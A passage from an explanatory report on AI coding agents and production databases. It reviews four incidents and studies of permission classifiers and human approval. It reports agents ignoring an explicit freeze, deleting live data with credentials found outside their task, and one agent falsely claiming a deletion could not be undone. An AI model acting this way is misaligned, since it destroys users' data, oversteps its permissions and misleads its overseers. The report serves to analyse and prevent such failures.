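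The conflict rate is probably a poor guide to databases like the shop's. Sheng and colleagues attribute it to GitLake's tables being generated by code, so a conflict arises only when two people or agents change the same code at once. The shop's tables change whenever a customer buys something. GitLake also tracks versions of whole tables. At 40 orders a minute, production would have a new version of the orders table every second or two, and any fork that had also changed that table would be out of date almost immediately.

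The number of attempts may also make GitLake look better than it is. Every successful run ends in an automatic merge, and if the 100,000 attempts include those merges, many were routine jobs with no other changes to conflict with. The conflict rate also counts only problems that the merge detects, so Ana's wrong tier and the five surplus platinum customers would both count as clean merges.

Sheng and colleagues also tested their design with Alloy, a tool that searches a simplified model of a system for sequences of steps that break its rules. It found a way for a failed run to damage production:

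1. A run updates the sales table on its temporary branch and fails before it updates the revenue report.
2. GitLake leaves the branch open so that somebody can investigate.
3. Another agent makes a new branch from the unfinished one.
4. That agent merges its branch into production, which now has new sales and old revenue.

Each step is allowed, but together they publish the half-finished work that temporary branches exist to contain. This happened in the model, and Sheng and colleagues don't report a case from a customer. They could forbid agents to branch from a failed run, but such branches let an agent fix the error and continue from the failed step instead of starting again. They leave the solution to future work. A verifier that ran at every merge and compared the revenue report with the sales table would catch this particular case.

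An old fork adds to storage costs and is also a risk, because somebody may later build on it or promote it by mistake. Neon's complete tool deletes its temporary branch even if the user rejects the migration, and the branch's name includes the date and time so that people can find any left behind. The shop should keep its fork for comparison until the tiers have passed the same checks in production, then delete it. If an attempt fails, the shop can keep that fork for debugging but should immediately block merges from it and from any fork made from it.

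## Can the agent still reach production? What the incidents show

A promotion gate checks only the changes sent through it. If the agent can also log in to production, or delete the server that hosts the database, it can bypass the gate, even by accident. Four incidents from 2025 and 2026 show how agents did this. Most of the detail comes from the people who lost data and the companies whose products they were using, and both had reasons to play down their own part.

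Some accounts also quote the agent explaining its actions. The commands it ran are better evidence, because a language model writes such an explanation afterwards, when someone asks for it, and the explanation may have little to do with what produced the commands.

### One database for testing and live use

Jason Lemkin founded SaaStr, a community for people who build and sell business software. In July 2025 he spent nine days building an app for it with Replit's agent. The app used one database for both development and live records, which SaaStr says it hadn't realised.

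Lemkin declared a freeze and told the agent eleven times, in capital letters, not to change anything. The agent ran commands anyway and deleted the records of more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025). It needed no special credential, because its ordinary connection gave it access to the live data. The exact command isn't clear, but Analytics India Magazine reports, from Lemkin's screenshots, that the agent had found an empty database and assumed a "push" would be safe. In several database tools, a push changes the tables to match the schema in the code and can delete data that no longer fits, so the agent may have run a command like this.

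The agent then told Lemkin that he couldn't roll back the deletion, but he recovered the data. The Stack notes that Replit's quick-start guide described a rollback that covered database changes. The agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups, which may explain the wrong answer. If Lemkin had believed it, he might have started re-entering some 2,400 records by hand.

Replit responded mainly by separating development and production databases. According to Tom's Hardware, its chief executive, Amjad Masad, said this would prevent such deletions "categorically". Replit also improved its rollback, gave the agent access to the documentation and began work on a planning mode in which the agent can't change anything. SaaStr doubted that this mode would enforce a freeze.

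The separation matters most because it works even when the agent ignores instructions. To create this separation, Replit gives the `DATABASE_URL` setting a different value in each environment. A user could undo this protection by saving the login for another live database in the project's secrets, which the agent can check.

### A clean-up that deleted the real servers

Alexey Grigorev runs the course platform of DataTalks.Club, which teaches data engineering online. On 26 February 2026 he was using Claude Code to move a different website to AWS. The agent used Terraform, a program that creates and deletes servers and other cloud resources to match a written description. Terraform records the resources it manages in a state file.

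Writing as alexeyondata, in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, Grigorev describes what went wrong:

1. To save perhaps $5 to $10 a month, he added the new website to the Terraform setup that already managed the course platform. Claude advised him to keep them separate.
2. He had changed computers and left the state file on the old one. Terraform therefore had no record of the existing servers and began creating new ones. Grigorev noticed and stopped it.
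3. He asked the agent to find and delete the duplicates. Meanwhile, he copied the old Terraform folder to his new computer and told the agent about it.
4. The agent unpacked the folder and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the production servers.
5. When it couldn't finish deleting the duplicates individually, it proposed `terraform destroy`, which deletes everything in the state file. Grigorev thought this sounded logical and didn't stop it.

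The command deleted the course platform's database, servers and network, as well as the database's automated snapshots. The database held two and a half years of students' homework and projects.

Grigorev doesn't describe the credential, but the agent presumably used the AWS login on his computer, which had permission to delete production. Fortune (2026) traces the loss to a setup mistake on the new laptop. That mistake started the confusion, but it would have been far less serious if the login hadn't been able to delete the database.

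AWS support found a snapshot that Grigorev couldn't see in his own account and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. One table contained 1,943,200 rows. To get help quickly, he had to buy a support plan that added about 10% to his bill.

Grigorev turned on deletion protection, moved the state file to shared storage and created backups that Terraform doesn't manage. He also stopped letting agents run Terraform. Every night, a program now restores the latest backup to a new database and runs a query on it, so he should find out within a day if the backups stop working. He reports no changes by AWS or Anthropic.

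### A token created for web domains

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for bookings and payments, and it rented its servers from Railway, a cloud host. On Friday 24 April 2026, an agent using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in the code editor Cursor was doing routine work in PocketOS's staging environment. It found a credential that didn't match and tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, the virtual disk that holds a database's files.

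PocketOS's founder, Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent looked for a token and found one in a file unrelated to its task. The company had created the token to add and remove web domains. The agent used it to call `volumeDelete` in Railway's API, with the ID of the volume that held the production database.

The deletion took nine seconds and also removed the volume's backups. Crane's newest usable copy was three months old. On Saturday morning, the rental firms had no record of the customers who arrived to collect cars. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. By Monday, Railway had recovered the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026).

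Crane and Railway disagree about whether users can limit what a Railway token can do. Crane writes that they can't limit it by operation, environment or resource, so every token has full access. In Railway's reply, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab lists account, workspace and project tokens, and says that users can restrict a project token to one environment. PocketOS had an account token, which has the most access. Abdelwahab admits that Railway's setup process didn't make the choice obvious and that the easiest route gave the token too much access.

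Crane seems to be wrong that Railway's tokens can't be restricted by environment, but may be right that they can't be restricted by operation. A token restricted to staging would have protected the live database. But PocketOS may have needed the token to manage production's web domains, and Abdelwahab doesn't describe any ordinary token that can manage only domains. So even the narrowest token that could do the job might have been able to delete the production volume. Railway offers finer permissions, but it designed them for outside apps that act on a user's behalf.

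They also differ on the backups. Crane quotes a warning in Railway's documentation that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. Abdelwahab writes that the call made the backups look unavailable, and that Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site. Crane wrote before the recovery, when Railway still couldn't tell him after 30 hours whether it could restore anything. Customers can't plan on using a backup that only the host can see, even if one saved PocketOS.

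Railway already gave customers 48 hours to undo a volume deletion made in its dashboard, but deletions through its API were immediate. Eleven days before the PocketOS incident, another customer had deleted the wrong production volume with the same API call, and a Railway employee explained this difference in *Postgress volume lost* (2026). The customer's own post, *PostgresSQL Volume lost* (2026), describes a manual repair and doesn't mention an agent.

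After the PocketOS incident, Railway extended its 48-hour deletion delay to the API and to backups. It now also emails customers a link for cancelling a deletion, according to its reply to a customer, meirelon, in *Detached volumes can't be deleted*. Meirelon saw the volumes still listed, assumed the deletions had failed and kept repeating them. An agent could easily do the same, and might then look for a more forceful command. Tom's Hardware found no statement from Cursor or Anthropic about the PocketOS incident.

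### A live database in place of a disposable one

In July 2026, a developer connected Claude Opus 5 directly to the live Supabase database of a personal website, according to *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026). The developer was reworking some pages that compare software tools and let the agent run commands and repair the schema by itself. The agent wiped the database within about ten minutes.

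The agent ran `prisma migrate diff`, which reports the differences between two versions of a schema. Prisma, a tool for managing schemas and migrations, works out what schema a set of migrations produces by running them on a shadow database. Prisma's *About the shadow database* describes this as a temporary second database that Prisma normally creates and deletes automatically. Hosting companies often don't let Prisma create and delete databases, so the user has to supply one. Prisma then empties whatever database it is given, without asking for confirmation.

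The agent gave Prisma the address of the production database. Prisma reset all 22 tables and began rebuilding them from an outdated folder of migrations. The tables for blog posts and API keys disappeared because the old migrations didn't include them. The site also lost its user records, reviews and almost 130 entries about tools. The developer later recovered or rebuilt most of the content, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026).

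People can make this mistake too. In *Production database dropped by shadow-database-url mistake*, Railway customer azarapersi describes running the same command with a production address and losing every table. The customer doesn't mention an agent.

Prisma published its response on 30 July. Madden (2026) writes in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* that Prisma's new version has no shadow database and no command for resetting a database. The new version plans a migration by comparing two recorded versions of the schema, without connecting to any database. Version 6.15 already refused to run Prisma's most destructive commands when it detected an agent, unless a person consented.

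Prisma 8 also stores a marker of the schema version in each database, and a migration runs only if the marker matches the version it starts from. Madden says this stops a migration sent to the wrong database. It should often work, but a fresh fork of production has the same marker, so a migration meant for the fork would also pass the check on production. Madden concedes that no tool can stop a program that has production's login from connecting directly and running any command.

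### Infrastructure tokens

An infrastructure token is a secret string that a program sends to a cloud provider to prove it may manage servers, disks or other resources. PocketOS's token was one, and Grigorev's AWS login gave the same kind of access.

These credentials bypass the database's own permissions, because a request to delete the disk never goes through PostgreSQL. Even if the shop restricts its `tier_agent` role to a single column, an agent with these credentials can still delete all 500 GB.

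A fork doesn't stop an agent from reaching production. PocketOS's agent was already working in staging, away from the production database, but a token in an unrelated file gave it access to production. A fork of production would have given the agent a better copy to work on, but it could still have used the token.

Forks can make the problem worse, because an agent that creates its own forks needs permission to manage databases at the provider, and that permission may cover the parent too. The shop could avoid this by having a separate program create each fork and give the agent only the fork's login.

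Vendors offer some ways to keep powerful credentials from agents. Railway recommends its tool server, which uses short-lived tokens, stores none on the user's disk and lets the user choose which projects the agent can reach. An agent could still misuse one of the tools, or ignore the server and use an old token it finds on the laptop, so Abdelwahab's claim that the server's fixed set of tools makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue is too strong.

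Prisma plans a service that will run migrations for its customers, so that neither the agent nor the developer needs a login to the production database. The agent would instead have a token for Prisma's API, and the customer would need to know what else that token allows.

In three of the losses, the agent acted on the wrong target. One was apparently trying to remove duplicate servers, another to delete a staging volume and the third to use a disposable database. All three also had access to production, so a mistake involving an old state file, a volume ID or a misplaced address was enough to cause the damage. This happened at PocketOS even though Crane had told the agent not to run destructive commands. A credential that worked only on the disposable copy would have made the same mistakes harmless.

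Before the shop gives its agent a fork, an administrator can find out what else the agent can reach by opening a session with the agent's settings and trying a few harmless things:

- connect to the production database
- ask the cloud provider to list the company's databases
- search the files, settings and saved logins for other credentials

If the provider's list includes the production database, the agent has a credential that can at least list that database, and the administrator should check whether it can also delete it. The safest setup is a separate machine that holds only the fork's login, with network rules that block the production database and the provider's management API. The administrator should repeat the test whenever somebody gives the agent new files, since Grigorev supplied the state file that led to his database's deletion halfway through the job.

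### Backups that disappear with the database

The commands that deleted Grigorev's and Crane's databases also deleted or hid their backups. Backups like these still help if an agent runs a bad update or empties a table, but they are much less useful if it deletes the server or disk.

Storing backups separately isn't enough if the same login controls both them and the production database. Grigorev's new backups would survive `terraform destroy`, and he keeps older versions of some of them. But he admits that a command could remove his deletion protection, and he doesn't mention keeping the backups in a separate AWS account. An agent with broad enough AWS rights might still delete them all.

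The shop could keep backups in a second cloud account used only for that purpose, and never store that account's login on a developer's laptop. The second account would copy the production database every night using a read-only login. The copies would then survive even if an agent destroyed everything in the main account. The shop might still lose up to a day's orders (57,600) unless it also sent the write-ahead log to the second account throughout the day.

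Railway's 48-hour delay protects customers differently, by giving them time to cancel a deletion. This works only if somebody notices within that time. Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes, but a company that lost a rarely used archive might not miss it for weeks.

### What might have prevented each loss

The table gives a judgement on each case because nobody can rerun them. The last column assumes the agent gets a fork for its database work but keeps all its other credentials.

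| Case | Narrower permissions | Review of the command | A fork alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit and SaaStr | Yes, once the test and live data were separate | Probably, if Replit had enforced it | Yes |
| DataTalks.Club | Yes, without the right to delete the database server | Yes, if Grigorev had read the list of resources to delete | No |
| PocketOS | Yes, with a token for staging only | Probably | No |
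| Claude Opus 5 | Yes, with a read-only login | Uncertain | Yes, if its login replaced production's |

Forks help when the agent damages data through its ordinary database connection. They fail in the other two cases because the agents weren't using that connection. Grigorev's agent was managing servers, and a fork of the course database wouldn't have kept the original off the list of resources Terraform managed.

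Grigorev in effect reviewed `terraform destroy` and found the agent's reason convincing, but a list of what Terraform was about to delete would have included his production database. At PocketOS, the call contained only a volume's ID, so a reviewer couldn't have told whether the volume belonged to staging or production. Even so, a reviewer should have asked why fixing a credential required deleting a disk. The Prisma command would have been the hardest to catch, because a command called `diff` sounds as if it only reads.

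Narrower permissions would have prevented all four incidents, but it is easier to see which permission mattered after an incident than before it. Crane, for example, didn't know that a token for managing domains could delete a database.

### How often this happens

These four incidents show how agents can reach production, but not how often they do, because people rarely write about sessions in which an agent added a column and nothing went wrong. Teams that use forks successfully rarely write about it either, so the incidents also can't show which arrangement loses the least data.

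The largest count is in *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, from the security company Cyera. Halamish and Tokarev (2026) started with 7,246 public records of AI incidents from September 2023 to May 2026, taken from incident databases, the security press and online discussions. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to clean and group the records, then reviewed the results by hand. This left 344 incidents relevant to companies. In 188 of them, an AI system caused harm in a company's production systems with no attacker involved.

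The three main categories in the breakdown add up to 218 incidents rather than 188, perhaps because some incidents belong to more than one category. The text gives 65 cases of deleted data or code, while the chart gives 69. These cases also include deleted files and code histories, so the number of lost databases must be smaller. Other categories include robotaxis that stopped and stranded their passengers.

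Halamish and Tokarev found only 27 cases from January to November 2025, followed by a sharp rise that they attribute to agents' growing autonomy. Wider use of agents or more interest from journalists could also have caused the rise. They say the controls they recommend would have prevented most of the 344 incidents, but they describe no test of this, and their employer sells security products.

The 65 deletions can't be turned into a failure rate, because nobody has published the number of tasks agents performed and many deletions probably go unreported. In the earlier example, where each task saved $50 and each deletion lost $2 million, the shop broke even at one deletion in 40,000 tasks. If the 65 deletions were the only ones in 10 million tasks, the rate would be about one in 154,000, and the shop would make money on average. If they happened over 1 million tasks, the rate would be about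 one in 15,400, and the shop would lose money on average.

Surveys do give a rate, but it is the share of organisations affected. Infosecurity Magazine's *Unchecked AI Agents Cause Cybersecurity Incidents at Two Thirds of Firms* describes research by the Cloud Security Alliance and the vendor Token Security, which found that two thirds of organisations had a security incident related to AI agents within a year. This counts a company once whether it had a brief disruption or lost all its data, and the incidents weren't limited to databases.

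There is no fair comparison with people either. The two other Railway customers had similar accidents, with no mention of an agent. Cloud hosts could provide better figures. Railway now delays every volume deletion, so it could count how many its customers cancel, including the mistakes that nobody posts about. But it would first have to distinguish agents from people, and Abdelwahab says its API handled the PocketOS agent's request exactly as it would have handled one from a deployment script.

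## Do reviewers catch dangerous changes, and does a fork help them?

Grigorev could have stopped `terraform destroy` but let it run. In several 2026 experiments, people approved agents' dangerous actions often enough that his decision looks ordinary.

### What 1,053 testers let through

For the largest of these experiments, which Anthropic published in August, a research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers. They knew they were in a coding study, but not which behaviour the vendor was measuring. They worked in a test environment and answered the agent's permission prompts. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. The dangerous command did not run even if the tester approved it.

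The testers refused the command 143 times out of 1,053, or 13.6%. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also published how far the two overlapped, from which the other numbers follow:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers stopped only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed. If the vendor had added the testers as a second check after the classifier, the share of commands stopped would have risen from 89.0% to 89.6%.

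Testers also blocked a smaller share of dangerous commands as sessions went on, falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue, the usual explanation, may account for only part of the drop, because people who click quickly reach their fiftieth prompt sooner, and Anthropic doesn't say whether the dangerous prompt came at a random point. Fatigue can't be the main problem, since testers approved about five in six dangerous commands even early in a session.

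The testers had no project of their own to lose, and a developer who would have to explain a missing database might read more carefully. Anthropic sells the product that contains the classifier and published the result to explain why it was making auto mode the default. It did not report how many harmless commands the testers or the classifier refused in this experiment, and a reviewer who refused everything would have scored 100%. The commands were also clearly dangerous, and both scores might be lower for changes like the shop's deletion of inactive customers, which has a sensible-looking `WHERE` clause.

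Simon Willison, an independent developer, accepted the finding about people the day after it appeared, but pointed out that auto mode would still have let 11% of the commands through. He also wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate results on hostile instructions. He concluded that he should find a way to run agents without access to anything they could damage.

People did much better in Ting Yan's *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), which asked 113 people without software backgrounds to supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its task. Yan's figures imply that people who approved each action separately blocked roughly 60% of those seven, about as many as an automated reviewer did. A third group wrote standing rules in advance and blocked only about 40%, mostly because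 they chose "ask me" for nearly everything and then said yes.

The gap between 60% and 13.6% is most likely due to how often bad actions appeared. Yan's participants saw one every two or three prompts, while Anthropic's testers saw one in a whole session. A colleague who approves the shop's migrations will see mostly harmless ones, so their situation is closer to that of the testers.

### Approvals and harm in everyday use

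Anthropic reports that in everyday use, Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts. That doesn't prove they are careless, because if only one command in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of them. It is more telling that by June 2026, a quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission prompts switched off.

Users may give up on approval prompts partly because the prompts contain so little information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 user reports about agents and files, and finds that user review played a part in 105. In 80 of those, the agent's actions were approved automatically, and in 31 the prompt showed a command but not its effect. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They advise toolmakers not to treat repeated approvals as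 a lasting preference, because users also keep approving when they are tired.

The same Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent shows them. This is the most encouraging figure for human review, because it shows users push back on some kinds of request. But a user may reject a plan because it is dangerous, because it is badly designed or because they have thought of something to add, and Anthropic doesn't separate these reasons.

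Anthropic also looked for actual harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to such use of their data. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Severity 7 out of 10 meant production-level harm, such as deleting rows from a production database. Harm of at least that severity that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

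The pipeline picked out sessions that already looked suspicious, so these percentages don't measure the chance that a session goes wrong or show which mode is safer. Suppose people ran 100,000 sessions in each mode, and the pipeline flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 3,000 automatic ones. Then 63 manual sessions and 72 automatic ones would contain serious harm, making auto mode slightly worse. To rule this out, Anthropic would have to publish the number of flagged and total sessions in each mode. Users also choose their mode, and anyone who follows Anthropic's advice to check production changes by hand will do the riskiest work under manual approval.

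### How often the classifier is wrong

When Anthropic launched auto mode, it published the classifier's error rates. The classifier blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data outside and 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions. The 17% figure matters most for the shop, but with so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, later attacked the classifier with invented cases, and the miss rate on those fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened the classifier.

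An independent study, *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), found far worse results on deliberately ambiguous requests. The researchers gave Claude Code 128 tasks, such as cancelling jobs and cleaning up old files, and auto mode let through 81% of the actions that went too far. The classifier never checks edits to files in the project folder, which made up more than a third of all the changes, but it also missed 70.3% of the excessive actions it did check.

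In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) repeated the test in November with newer versions. Claude Code's checker blocked 11 of 24 actions outside the permitted scope (46%) and 19 of 52 permitted actions (37%), so it hardly distinguished between them. OpenAI's Codex let through 93% of the out-of-scope actions, and Alibaba's Qwen Code let through 80%.

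Much of this came from missing information rather than poor judgement. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old files from a set of experiments. The answer key allowed it to delete only the user's own files, but the request didn't mention that limit. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions across the three products, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in the output of any command. When Yang and colleagues added the rule to the request and submitted the same actions again, Claude Code's misses fell from 67% to 8%, and its wrong blocks from 42% to 2%. When they ran the tasks again from the start with the rule included, none of the three agents tried an out-of-scope action.

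Those rules were complete because they came from the answer key, and real users will forget some. Still, stating the rules in the request is the easiest improvement available. The shop could write, "Fill in the loyalty tier for existing customers. Do not add or delete any rows." The deletion would then plainly contradict the request.

Anthropic says auto mode is "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review" on high-stakes infrastructure, and advises checking such changes by hand. People did badly in Anthropic's own experiment, which seems to contradict that advice. The two are consistent only if careful review differs from answering prompts, with fewer decisions, more time for each and more to look at. Supporters of forks say a promotion gate provides these conditions.

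### Does it help to see the result?

A reviewer at a fork's gate can see a change's effect instead of imagining it from a command. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval designs, supports part of this argument. It finds that most prompts in real products show a one-line raw command, the least informative kind of prompt, while previews of changes and plans are the most informative. The 39% rejection rate for plans is also consistent with the argument, but those users were reading prose proposals before any work had happened, and no fork was involved.

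No published study seems to have measured how many dangerous changes reviewers catch when shown a data diff from a fork. The research on data diffs is about speed. Gou and colleagues, for example, timed diffs of up to a million changed rows and found their built-in version much faster than one written in SQL, but they did not have anyone read the output.

The nearest test is by Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. They had 80 volunteers approve or deny an agent's actions with email, documents and purchases. In one scenario the user allows the agent to send an auditor only summary totals, and the agent asks to send a file with an innocent name that it built from the raw invoices. Each group of 20 people saw a different amount of information:

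| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The exact action, the user's limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with the consequence spelled out | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Extra information clearly seems to have helped, although people also refused a few more safe requests. Whether spelling out the consequence helped is less certain. After adjustment, the group told the consequence approved 7.9 percentage points fewer unsafe requests than the group with the log, but the plausible range was from 19.7 fewer to 3.8 more. Half of the requests were malicious, so the volunteers had good reason to stay alert. Hossain and colleagues want future studies to vary how rare the violations are.

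Yang and colleagues found something similar in AI reviewers. Across ten model settings, showing the checker the output of earlier commands didn't help when the request was vague. It missed 58% of out-of-scope actions without the output and 62% with it. When the request stated the limits, the output cut misses from 9% to 2%. A reviewer needs to know what a result should be to recognise that it's wrong. Extending this to people is a guess, but a diff that shows 600,000 deleted customers next to the words "do not add or delete any rows" should be hard to approve by accident.

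Seeing results can also give people false confidence. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks with a coding agent. Participants could read the code and run it on their own examples, much as a reviewer can query a fork. In some tasks, the agent's code had a fault that the supplied checks didn't detect. The researchers had warned everyone that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants fixed the fault in 28 of 71 such tasks. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they failed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Those who found the fault spent 10.8 minutes on the task, against 5.8 for those who didn't.

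A better display may not fix this. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues designed a new display of an agent's work and tested it on 12 people (*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, 2026). With it, people found errors faster than with the old display but judged the answers no more accurately overall, and they were more confident when they missed an error. *Insights into Natural Language Database Query Errors* (2024) tested different aids for repairing faulty SQL queries and found that the choice of aid made no significant difference to people's accuracy.

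So a fork's diff probably helps reviewers catch some mistakes but not others. The mass deletion would stand out, but a wrong threshold for gold wouldn't, because 41,150 gold customers look as plausible as 41,200. The reviewer might also stop looking after seeing that the automatic checks passed.

Apart from the diff, a fork helps because the reviewer makes one decision about all the changes. If the agent instead asks before each of 60 commands, the reviewer makes 60 decisions, by which point Anthropic's testers caught about 5%. Even fresh testers caught only 17%, so asking less often can't be enough by itself. A team can also reduce the review to one decision without a fork, by reviewing a migration file in a pull request.

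### More changes than people can check

Forks that are easy to create may take up as much of reviewers' attention as they save. Sheng and colleagues describe human approval at the merge as a strength of GitLake, but they also warn that "verification will soon be the bottleneck". Agents can try out changes on any number of branches, but if a person has to review each one before it is merged, changes will pile up waiting for review. Several of the researchers work for the company that sells the system, so this warning goes against their own interest and deserves some weight.

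They suggest a workaround in which people query several branches at once and accept a partial answer without merging anything. That could suit an analyst who wants a revenue estimate, but it doesn't help the shop, where a customer at the checkout has to be either gold or silver.

The best evidence on how reviewers handle a surge of changes comes from ordinary code rather than database changes. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had told them to double their output with AI. The number of pull requests grew 3.1 times and the number of reviewers 1.5 times, so each reviewer faced about twice as many pull requests. The share of pull requests with a substantive human review fell from 39% to 21%, approvals without any comment doubled, and automatic reviewers soon covered more of the code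 than people did. AI-written changes also took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to the merge.

The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, so quality didn't visibly suffer. But He and colleagues warn that this measure misses outages and gradual deterioration. It is also less reassuring for databases, because a team can reverse a bad code change with another pull request but can't restore deleted customer records that way.

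Public projects show the same drift. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found that most AI-generated pull requests in a large GitHub dataset got no review, and that AI agents did most of the reviewing that took place. *The End of Code Review* (2026), a position paper, goes further and argues that agents should take over the checking because compulsory human review of their code gives only an "appearance of assurance". Its criticism of human review fits the evidence on people, but its proposal is hard to accept for production data while AI checkers approve most out-of-scope actions whenever the request is vague.

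A middle course is to send reviewers fewer changes. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who tires with every request, and finds that sending everything to that reviewer can be less safe than sending only some requests. This is a simulation, so it can't show what share is best to send, but Anthropic's fall from 17% to 5% suggests that the effect is real. The shop could let a program reject any script that deletes rows without permission and approve small changes to columns that can be recomputed, leaving the few remaining changes to colleagues. How well this works depends on the program's rules, because nobody reads the changes it approves.

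### An experiment that would settle it

To find out whether forks improve review, somebody would have to recruit people who review migrations for a living and give each of them 50 changes written by an agent, with one dangerous change at a random position. The experimenter would assign the reviewers at random to three groups:

- one sees the request and the script
- one also sees row counts from read-only queries on production, which need no fork
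- one also sees the diff from a fork and can query the fork

For half the dangerous changes, such as a deletion that cascades to the orders table, the problem should be visible in the diff, while the rest, such as a wrong threshold, should produce a diff that looks normal. The experimenter would record how many dangerous changes each group stopped, how many safe changes it refused and how long its reviews took.

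Suppose reviewers with only the script catch 14% of mistakes, about the rate in Anthropic's experiment. The study would need about 130 reviewers for each kind of mistake in each group, or about 800 people in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling to 28%. Anthropic's vendor hired more people than that, but experienced database reviewers are harder to find and cost more.

If the third group did clearly better than the second, that would justify using a fork at the promotion gate. If the two did equally well, the benefit would come from the information, which a team could get more easily from a few queries. If neither did better than the group that saw only the script, teams should put their effort into automatic rules and backups, and use forks only for isolation.

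A team can test its own reviewers on a small scale. Every few weeks, someone adds a harmful migration to the review queue, and the deployment system is set to block it whatever the reviewer decides. A mistaken approval then does no damage, and the team learns how often its reviewers catch harmful migrations.

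## Does a change that works on a fork work in production?

A reviewer who approves a change because it worked on a fork assumes that production will respond the same way. A fork of the shop's database has the same tables, the same 2 million customers and the same mistakes in their records, but no shoppers are using it.

### What a fork reproduces

Forks are most useful for finding old, odd data. Stratton and colleagues describe an agent that converts user IDs from text to numbers in a table of 40 million rows. The migration fails on a fork because 2,847 of the IDs aren't numbers. The example is probably invented, since the same number appears later in the post as a slow query's time in milliseconds, but the problem is realistic. Similarly, a check for missing tiers would find the shop's 300,000 imported customers on a fork, but not in a test database where every customer has a spending figure.

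Tests on a database much smaller than production can also miss failures. At GitLab, migrations often succeeded in staging and then failed in production, for example because queries timed out, as abrandl explained in *Database Testing* (2021). The staging database was less than 5% of the size of production, and its recent data had a different distribution. GitLab now tests new migrations on a clone of production and blocks the merge until the test succeeds, according to GitLab's *Database migration pipeline*.

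A good clone also uses the same query plans as production, because it has the same settings and the same statistics about the data. If a backfill has to read a whole table because an index is missing, the clone will reveal it. Running times are less reliable. *Query duration difference between Database Lab and production environments*, from the company whose clones GitLab uses, advises against comparing them directly, because the clones' file system can be noticeably slower. The company has an experimental estimator that corrects for this:

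```
estimated time = time not spent on the disk
               + read time / read ratio
               + write time / write ratio
```

Each ratio is production's disk speed divided by the clone's. Suppose a backfill takes 60 seconds on the clone, including 10 reading from disk and 30 writing to it, and production's disks are twice as fast. The 20 seconds not spent on the disk stay the same, so the estimate for production is 20 + 5 + 15 = 40 seconds. The estimate assumes that neither server is overloaded and that the backfill never waits long for a lock, which is much easier to guarantee on the clone.

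Even a realistic copy helps only if somebody tests the right thing on it. In a sample session from Neon, the agent adds a column on a branch and offers to apply the change to production after confirming that the column exists, a test that would also pass on an empty database.

### What a fork lacks

The first gap between a fork and production is drift, which happens when production data changes after the fork is made. Suppose the shop's migration also requires every customer to have a different email address. The fork contains no duplicates, so the migration succeeds there. Forty minutes later, the website accepts a second account with an existing address, and the same migration then fails in production. Even changes that run without errors can conflict with newer data when they are promoted.

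Testing the final script on a fresh fork just before promotion reduces drift to a few minutes, but new orders still arrive during the test. AWS's blue/green deployments keep a staging copy up to date by replicating production's changes to it, and can later switch live traffic to that copy. 李 lists them as suitable for major changes such as version upgrades, so they would be excessive for adding one column.

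The second gap is the load on the server. In production, the backfill competes with shoppers' queries for the processor, memory and disk. Any replicas, which are extra copies of the database that help answer queries, must also apply all the backfill's changes and may fall behind. 李 describes Aurora's branches as unsuitable for performance benchmarks.

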